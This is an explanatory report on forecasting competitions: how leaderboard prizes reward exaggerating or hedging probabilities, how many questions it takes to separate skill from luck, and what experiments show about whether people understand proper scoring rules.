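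*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best forecaster can't win. A single event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice has the best expected Brier score, 0.25 against 0.41 for each of the others, but she can't win because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she answered 100%, her expected score would worsen to 0.5, but her chance of winning would rise from zero to one half.

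The same problem affects people who have a clear opinion. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and her only rival believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, she wins only when the event doesn't happen. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever it does. Her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.012, while her chance of winning, by her own estimate, rises from 20% to 80%.

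### Four hundred guessers

Suppose a survey has ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 50%. Honest, well-informed entrants answer 50% every time and score 0.25 whatever happens. Another 400 entrants, about as many as took part in AI 2025, toss a coin for each question and answer either 90% or 10%. A right guess scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so a guesser with *k* wrong answers has a mean Brier score of 0.01 + 0.08*k*.

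The average guesser scores 0.41, which is very poor. But a guesser with at most two wrong answers scores 0.17 or better and beats every honest entrant. The chance of that is (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or 5.5%, so about 22 of the 400 guessers should do it. The winner will almost certainly have no more than one wrong answer and a score of 0.09 or better, which looks like remarkable foresight. Switching to the log score would not help, because guessers with two wrong answers would still beat the honest entrants.

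The next table shows what happens as the number of questions grows.

| Questions | Most wrong answers that still beat 0.25 | Chance for one guesser | Expected number among 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.1% | 8 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.13% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.002% | 0.006 |

A hundred questions are enough to weed out wild guessers, but not people who are only slightly wrong. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers contestants who answer 40% or 60% at random on 100 questions where the true probability is 50%. Each has around a 15% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so in a group of 400 such contestants, about 60 would beat that forecaster.

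### Winning by honest mistakes

None of these people needs to be gaming the ranking. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants in which nobody does. The questions have true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The contestants' typical errors are spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points reports the true probability plus or minus 10 points, at random, on each question.

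Between two people, the better forecaster usually wins. Someone with a typical error of 10 points beats someone with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and beats someone with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But in the full tournament of 300 contestants, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

The most accurate contestants all give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score. As a group, they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. Contestants with errors of around 10 points do slightly worse on average, but there are many of them and their answers differ. By luck, a few will have made most of their errors in the direction of what happened, which can put them ahead of the most accurate contestants.

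This result depends on the assumption that some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestants a typical error of 10 or 15 points, the more accurate ones became more likely to win, although the winner still came from further down the list than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, as most participants in AI 2025 were about revenue. Shared errors leave fewer chances for a lucky combination, so the paradox is probably weaker in real contests.

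### Exaggerating on purpose

A contestant who understands the role of luck can gamble on finishing first by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who report on the same event. Each cares partly about a payment based on a proper score and partly about beating the other. They typically do best by exaggerating towards 0% or 100%, so a well-calibrated forecaster can look overconfident. If participants' answers turn out to be too extreme, organisers can't tell from the answers alone whether people misjudged the world or were trying to win.

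Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much forecasters could gain by distorting their answers. In one tournament, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five quantities competed against 30 less accurate people under Metaculus's scoring at the time. This forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly, not much better than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, the benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller.

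Another simulation had 35 forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters took the question on which they were closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. These five were the most likely to finish in the top five, followed by the unskilled forecasters and then by skilled ones who exaggerated all their answers a little. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely. This kind of gamble does the least harm on a question near 50%. Going to 100% on a coin toss improves the Brier score for that question by 0.25 half the time and worsens it by 0.75 the other half, but a contestant who would otherwise finish tenth loses little by finishing twentieth.

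A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) examine a contest in which one person knows the true probabilities and everyone else answers 50%. They prove that she is more likely to win if she moves her answers towards 50%, however many questions there are. Suppose that on each of ten questions one outcome has a 90% chance. If she answers 90% each time, she beats the others outright if at most two of the likely outcomes fail to occur, which has a 93% chance. If she answers 70%, she still wins outright with three failures, so her chance rises to 98.7%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

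This refutes the common belief that honesty always becomes the best strategy in a long enough contest, but hedging can gain almost nothing. Over 100 such questions, an honest forecaster would fail to win less than once in a million contests. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters of similar ability who are unsure how the other will answer do best by staying close to their beliefs. The researchers expect exaggeration to help again in a larger group of good forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others.

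There is some evidence that real contestants do these things. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, to predict US college basketball results. He modelled the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner looked for answers that were likely to be right and that few competitors would give.

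MacKay describes hedging to protect his lead in his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup contest. With a few games left, he switched to more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. His new probabilities turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been submitting. Because their answers were now nearly identical, his rival had little chance of overtaking him.

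These accounts are good evidence that some capable people answer strategically, but not of how many do. Exaggeration makes winning more likely, so the share of exaggerators will be higher among winners than in the whole field. None of the three contests was about AI. Someone who fills in a survey out of curiosity, with no prize and little hope of coming first, has much less reason to exaggerate.

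Competition for places can also discourage people from sharing what they know. According to Sempere and Lawsen, the organisers of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress had to require at least three comments from each participant after a slow first round. One of the site's ten highest-ranked forecasters said they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prizes, because it was better for them not to share.

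### How many questions it takes to show skill

The difference between a good and a mediocre forecaster is small compared with the luck in any one outcome. Suppose that a series of independent events each have a true probability of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When the event happens, the first has the better Brier score by 0.07. When it doesn't, the second is better by 0.13. The first forecaster's average advantage per question is

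0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The standard deviation of the gap on one question is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, nine times the advantage itself. Over *N* questions, the standard deviation of the average gap shrinks to 0.092/√*N*. For an advantage of 0.01 to be significant at the usual 5% level, it has to be 1.96 times as large as that, which gives

*N* = (1.96 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 320

With 320 questions, the better forecaster still has only about a 50% chance of a significant lead, because the observed gap will be smaller than 0.01 half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 660 questions. The numbers are similar for the log score. At AI 2025's pace of eleven questions a year, reaching 320 would take 29 years.

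Larger differences in skill show up sooner. But the calculation also assumes that someone chose the two forecasters to compare before seeing the results. Results determine who tops a leaderboard, and the more people enter, the more luck the winner is likely to have had. MacKay suggests that in a 64-match contest like the World Cup one, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if they lead by more than 0.02. He himself won by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky. He thinks the ranks of the top 15 to 20 people are reliable only to within three to five places either way.

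A high rank is still some evidence of skill. Aldous cites research on the US intelligence agency's tournament in which the top performers, whom the organisers then put into elite teams, stayed highly accurate for two more years and across hundreds of questions. If the first year's ranking had been pure luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. Working in teams probably helped them too, so their later success doesn't show how much was due to individual skill. Someone who ranks high in a single short survey is probably better than average, but the people ten or twenty places below may be just as good.

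### One bet on the pace of AI

Questions about AI progress are not independent, so it takes more of them to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose that questions come in groups of five, like the benchmarks in AI 2025, and that the gap between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. Each group is then worth only 1.7 independent questions, and the number needed rises from 320 to about 960. If all the questions share a correlation of just 0.01, no number is enough, because even an endless list would contain only as much information as 100 independent questions.

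Correlation between questions also makes gambling more attractive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of questions about US politics in 2025, answered before the 2024 election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. Someone who answers every question as if one candidate will win has about a 50% chance of an excellent score.

The pace of AI progress could play the same role. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and ten milestones each have a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The honest answer to every question is still 50%, but someone who answers 90% to all ten beats the honest entrants 46% of the time, compared with 5.5% in the coin-toss example. Asking a hundred such questions slightly improves the gambler's odds, because the gambler then wins almost every time progress is fast.

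Repeating the contest in different years helps separate skill from luck. Someone who always bets everything on a year of fast AI progress has to be right about each year separately. If each year independently has a 50% chance of being fast, they have only a one-in-eight chance of being right three times in a row. However, the organisers have to wait several years before they know who is good.

### Remedies and what they cost

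More questions make luck matter less, but someone has to write, resolve and answer them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write and resolve questions. Their system produced 1,499 varied questions, and they estimate that about 96% were sound and that it resolved about 95% correctly. An expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question by hand. This approach is practical for testing AI forecasters, but human volunteers would each need about 125 hours to answer all the questions, even at five minutes per question.

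Organisers can also keep contestants from reacting to the standings. In later York contests, which used the log score, some players put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. MacKay recommends that everyone submit all their forecasts in advance, and Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard. A one-off survey like AI 2025 already takes all forecasts in advance. But Alice would still have no chance against Bob and Charlie, so this remedy removes only the gambling that depends on knowing one's position.

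Paying participants in direct proportion to their scores would make honest forecasts the best choice for anyone who cares only about the money. Organisers rarely do this, partly because many small payments attract less attention than one big prize and are more trouble to make. They also usually have a fixed budget, and dividing it in proportion to scores again gives participants a reason to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues point out that when a surprising outcome lowers everyone's scores, each point earns a larger share of the pot. Participants therefore have an incentive to shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

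Metaculus calls its squared prizes "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That is fair for contestants who want to maximize their expected winnings, but the questions in AI tournaments will often not be independent enough. It also doesn't apply to contestants who would rather finish first than earn a slightly larger expected prize. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50 and gives that money to people with higher scores, so a contestant who expects to finish just under the threshold has a reason to gamble.

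Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is to add chance. It works as follows for *n* contestants:

1. Score everyone's answer to a question with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. For each contestant, subtract the average score of all the others.
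3. Give each contestant a chance of 1/*n* plus 1/*n* times this difference. The chances always add up to 1.
4. Draw one winner for the question using those chances.
5. Repeat this for every question. Whoever has won the most draws gets the prize, and a further draw settles any tie.

The next table applies the first three steps to Alice, Bob and Charlie, assuming that the event happens.

| | Answer | Score | Average of the other two | Chance of winning the draw |
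|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 38.7% |
| Bob | 90% | 0.99 | 0.47 | 50.7% |
| Charlie | 10% | 0.19 | 0.87 | 10.7% |

If the event doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie trade places and Alice keeps her 38.7%. Overall, Bob and Charlie each have a 30.7% chance, and Alice, who was previously certain to lose, is now the favourite. If she answered 100% instead, her chance would fall to 30.3%. A contestant's chance in the draw is their own proper score, rescaled, minus something they can't influence, so honesty maximises it. With several questions, the proof also requires contestants to believe that one question tells them nothing about the others, which is again doubtful for AI. Organisers can avoid that requirement by holding the draw on just one randomly chosen question, but the result then depends even more on luck.

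The main drawback of this method is its reliance on luck. With *n* contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/*n* chance of winning each question's draw. With 400 contestants and eleven questions, that gives them at most about a 5% chance of winning even one draw. Usually eleven different people would win one draw each and a random tie-break would decide the prize, which few participants would accept as a ranking.

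The best forecaster will win if there are enough questions, but guaranteeing even a near-best winner can take hundreds of thousands. For 100 contestants, Frongillo and colleagues estimated that the original guarantee needs around a million questions to ensure a winner whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. They proved a tighter bound, but it still requires about 440,000 questions for 95% certainty. These are worst-case figures, and a typical contest might need far fewer.

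Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose an alternative that tolerates a little dishonesty. It also picks the winner by chance, but uses a standard machine-learning method in which a small change to one answer can only slightly change anyone's chance of winning. Contestants may still gain by misreporting their beliefs, but only if their answers stay close to those beliefs. As the number of contestants grows, the number of questions needed rises about as slowly as it would in an ordinary ranking where everyone was honest. For 100 contestants, the guarantee for such an honest ranking requires about 1,500 questions.

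## Experiments on whether people understand scoring rules

A scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy without participants realising it. Economists often pay participants in experiments to report what they expect to happen, so they have tested how people respond to proper scoring rules. In the clearest tests, researchers ask people to report a known probability, such as the chance of a particular dice roll. Anyone who understands the rule and wants the highest average payment should report that probability, but many people report a different one.

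### Why a cautious person shades towards 50%

Suppose a survey pays $8 × (1 − Brier score) for one question, and a participant believes the event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. Reporting 74% earns $7.46 if it happens and $3.62 if it doesn't, which lowers the average payment by only 3 cents and raises the worst payment by 74 cents. A risk-averse person, who would give up some average income for steadier income, may prefer to report 74%. If four times as much money is worth only twice as much to them, 74% is their best answer.

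Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that the more risk-averse people are, the closer to 50% they should answer under the Brier score, the log score and every other proper rule that pays equally for both outcomes when the answer is 50%.

In one experiment, 301 current and former students in Burkina Faso reported the probabilities of 30 dice events and were paid based on the Brier score. On average, they overstated low probabilities and understated high ones. This bias grew when the researchers raised the top payment above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. People paid a flat fee gave less biased but noisier answers.

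Some participants also received a bonus if the event happened, and they reported lower probabilities, especially for likely events. This makes sense for a cautious person, because a lower report raises the score payment when the event doesn't happen and there is no bonus. Similarly, an employee with shares in an AI company might understate the chance of high AI revenue, though a survey with small or no prizes gives them little reason to.

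Risk aversion can't explain all the results. When Armantier and Treich described events so that the same probabilities were harder to work out, the answers moved even closer to 50%. They suggest that people treated these probabilities as unknown, but some people may have chosen a number near the middle because they couldn't do the calculation. Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, propose loss aversion, which means that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. This can also explain why people with moderate beliefs often answer exactly 50%.

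Researchers can try to undo the bias afterwards. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) develops a correction for attitudes to risk. If someone reports 74% for events with a known 80% chance, researchers can treat a later answer of 74% as a belief of 80%. The method requires asking each person many extra questions, which few volunteers for an AI survey would be willing to answer. Armantier and Treich also point out that the correction may depend on how hard those questions are.

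### Paying in chances to win a prize

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) tested a rule under which the organisers draw a random number and award a fixed prize if the participant's error is smaller than that number. If the error is the Brier score and the random number is between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score. Since the prize is fixed, participants should want the highest chance of winning, whether they avoid risk or seek it. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, answers were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than when the Brier score determined the amount of money.

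The next table shows the chances for someone who believes an event is 80% likely.

| Answer | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The binarized rule quickly became economists' preferred method. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) then tested whether telling people more about the rule's incentives makes them more honest.

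Danz and colleagues recruited 299 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in five groups of about 60. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. Participants saw on screen the chance that it would choose red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and then had to state how likely red was. They only had to repeat the number, and the researchers call any other answer a false report.

Everyone read that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning the $8 prize. The groups differed in what else they learned. One group saw the two chances of winning beside every answer they considered, and a second group also had a calculator that combined the two into an overall chance. A third read only a short description of how the random draws decided the prize, and a fourth learned nothing more. The fifth, the feedback group, started with the same information as the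 fourth, but after each round they saw the chance of winning they had earned.

| What participants saw | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of these, towards 50% | Of these, towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside every answer | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Short description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
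| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The last two columns are percentages of all answers to questions where the chance wasn't 50%. The remaining false reports were on the wrong side of 50%.

Showing people the numbers roughly doubled the share of false reports, and the average false report in this group was about 17 percentage points off. Only 15% of the group gave the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who knew only that accuracy pays best. Yet 70% of the group that saw the numbers later agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess, so asking participants whether they answered honestly is a poor check.

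### Testing the explanation

Danz and colleagues attribute the false reports to the incentives rather than to confusion about the task. The groups had the same task and prize and differed only in the information they received, which supports this explanation. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since a separate test of participants' risk attitudes didn't predict their false reports.

Some people probably had trouble combining the two chances into one. The calculator did this for them, and the share of false reports when the chance wasn't 50% fell from 52.8% to 39.8%, though the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.056). Danz and colleagues attribute about 25% of these false reports to this difficulty, 37% to other features of the incentives and 38% to the task itself. These shares are rough because the groups had 60 people each.

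Others seem to have wanted protection against the unlikely outcome. Someone who believes 80% and reports 70% lowers their chance of the prize by 5 percentage points if the event happens and raises it by 15 if it doesn't. This looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that the event is four times as likely to happen as not. One participant wrote that they were averse to risk and mostly stayed near 50% because this guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. But someone who believed 80% and reported it had a better chance, 84%.

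Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides updated in March 2026, that every proper scoring rule has the same trade-off. For someone who believes an event is 80% likely, a slightly lower answer gains four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it loses if it does. Switching from the Brier score to the log score would therefore not remove the temptation to give a lower answer.

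Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without a forecasting task. They let 162 people choose among eleven pairs of chances like those in the table above, and told them how likely each half of the pair was to count. When one half had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% of people chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one, and 19.8% chose one closer to the nearer extreme. This is good evidence that the incentives themselves draw people towards the middle.

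The explanation fits the feedback group less well. Danz and colleagues write that this group's bias towards the centre grew over time, but most of the additional false reports were shifted towards the extremes. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of answers were shifted that way and 8.7% towards 50%. These figures come from only about 70 answers, but they suggest that some people learned to exaggerate from rounds in which a bolder answer would have earned more. Survey participants who study their scores one question at a time could make the same mistake.

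Danz and colleagues also tested forecasts, rather than reports of a known probability, by asking 142 students how likely they were to come first in a group of four on an arithmetic task. Without the numbers, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Shading forecasts towards the middle could similarly hide a real disagreement between two groups in a survey.

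Danz and colleagues also found the effect in an online test with 60 people per group, where payment was based directly on the Brier score instead of a lottery. Information about the incentives again increased false reports, particularly when the chance wasn't 50% (39.2% against 25.6%). Their 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concludes that the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

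### A failed replication

Healy and Kagel did not find the same problem. They had people answer the same eleven questions both individually and in pairs, and each pair had to agree on a number by text chat. The researchers could check the chats for deliberate misreporting, which they couldn't detect from the answers alone.

On three easy questions with known answers, individuals who saw the binarized rule's numbers were right 97%, 85% and 84% of the time, compared with 92%, 94% and 74% for those who didn't. Of the 61 pairs who saw the numbers, eleven discussed how different answers would change their chances, but only two departed from a belief they had stated. One of these pairs thought that 90% of a university's students would know the capital of Australia, but answered 100% because the calculator seemed to show the highest chance for that answer.

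Healy also ran a version with 502 US adults online and concludes that the Pittsburgh result doesn't replicate. He suggests that Danz and colleagues' slider made it hard to give exact answers, and that participants may have overlooked a probability that changed on every screen. The slider can't be the whole explanation, because the Pittsburgh participants who saw no numbers used it too and were much more accurate. Even if we ignore errors of up to five points, 40.6% of reports were false when the chance wasn't 50%. But numbers that change as people move a slider might distract them from the stated probability, in which case the problem would be the screen design rather than proper scoring rules.

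A separate *Replication Report* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original Pittsburgh data, so it can't show whether the effect appears elsewhere. So far, there is good evidence that detailed payoff information can make answers worse, but the evidence is mixed on whether it usually does.

Healy tested an improper rule, which pays best for answers of 0% or 100%. In preliminary data from just over 30 people, only one person mentioned this in the chats, and their partner dismissed it. Individuals gave slightly more extreme answers, and pairs didn't change theirs. Many people may therefore report honestly because that is the natural way to answer a question, rather than because they understand the incentives. Whether a rule is proper probably matters most for the few participants who study it to win.

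### Should organisers show the formula?

The simplest alternative is to tell participants that they will earn the most by answering honestly, and leave out the details. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it robustly improves accuracy. The review describes a study in which this method worked better than proper scoring. In the Pittsburgh experiment, only one of the 60 people who received no details asked to see them afterwards.

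More complicated incentives don't clearly justify the extra time and effort either. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) reports no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee, the binarized rule and another incentivised method when people reported probabilities that the researchers had given them. The flat fee took the least time. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that two incentivised methods required significantly more mental effort than asking people what they thought.

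There is also a case for giving details about the incentives. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, people who received no information about them did about as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones. Healy suggests that the details distract people from easy problems and help them focus on hard ones. Questions about AI progress are hard, so this is a serious argument, although the result is preliminary.

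The statement that honesty pays best also has to be true. According to the 2024 review, this statement can be deceptive when payment depends on other people's answers, as in reciprocal scoring. It can also be false when there is a prize for first place, in which case organisers can truthfully say only that honesty gives the best expected score.

Participants also need the formula to understand their rank, a use these experiments didn't test. Being told that honest forecasting is the best strategy doesn't explain why someone came 150th. Danz and colleagues object to secrecy too, writing that a "black-box" method goes against the purpose of offering incentives.

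The experiments suggest that an organiser could state that honesty gives the best expected score, explain the formula with an example on a separate page, and leave changing payoffs off the answer form. In Pittsburgh, the short description led to nearly as few false reports as giving no details. In Healy's online study, 95% of people passed a comprehension test when the binarized rule's details appeared only in the instructions, compared with 86% when they also appeared beside each question. The pass rate was 98% for people who received no details, but they had less to understand. None of these studies tested exactly this combination, and the Pittsburgh description deliberately avoided formulas.

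### What is known about forecasting communities

Most people in these experiments were students or paid online participants. Entrants to AI surveys are volunteers, and many have worked with AI or made forecasts before. They may understand scoring rules better, but they also have to interpret relative scores, question weights and time averages, which the experiments left out.

The best evidence from a forecasting community comes from Metaculus, which explains on its help page that it uses Baseline and Peer scores partly because always-negative log scores "proved unintuitive". Sempere and Lawsen also reported in 2021 that new users were often surprised by small scores for correct forecasts. But neither source shows how many people were confused or whether the confusion changed their forecasts.

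Other entries on the help page explain why extreme predictions don't improve the expected score and why the community forecast usually has a positive Peer score. These entries are weaker evidence because users may have asked about these things often, or the staff may only have expected them to. A Metaculus discussion page invites questions from newcomers "confused by scoring" and, a few lines later, from a "grizzled veteran" with the same problem. This suggests that experience doesn't always help, but the invitation is joking and doesn't come from a participant describing their own confusion.

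Some users understand the scores well. When Metaculus announced the Baseline and Peer scores, a reader immediately asked whether people could collect endless Baseline points by copying the community forecast. Staff agreed that copying would earn a high total and said they were watching for it.

The superforecaster who misread the expert panel's question about vote shares and the Manifold trader who confused doublings with doubling time both misunderstood what they were forecasting, which is different from misunderstanding the score. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and De Haan (2022) tested a tool similar to the one Metaculus users work with and measured how easy it was to use and understand. Their experiment examined how people enter forecasts, not whether they understand their scores.

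None of the experiments described here measured whether entrants to an AI survey understand their scores. Many plausibly assume that a negative Peer score means a bad forecast, or that a single missed range means overconfidence, but so far this is mostly a guess based on how easy the mistakes are to make.

An organiser could run a simple test by showing the scoring formula to a random half of the entrants and asking everyone one question with a known probability, such as a dice roll. With 421 respondents, as in AI 2025, a difference of about 13 percentage points between the halves in the share who misreport that probability would probably be detectable. After the results came out, the organiser could ask both halves what they can conclude from a Peer score of −14.5 on a forecast of 80% for something that happened.
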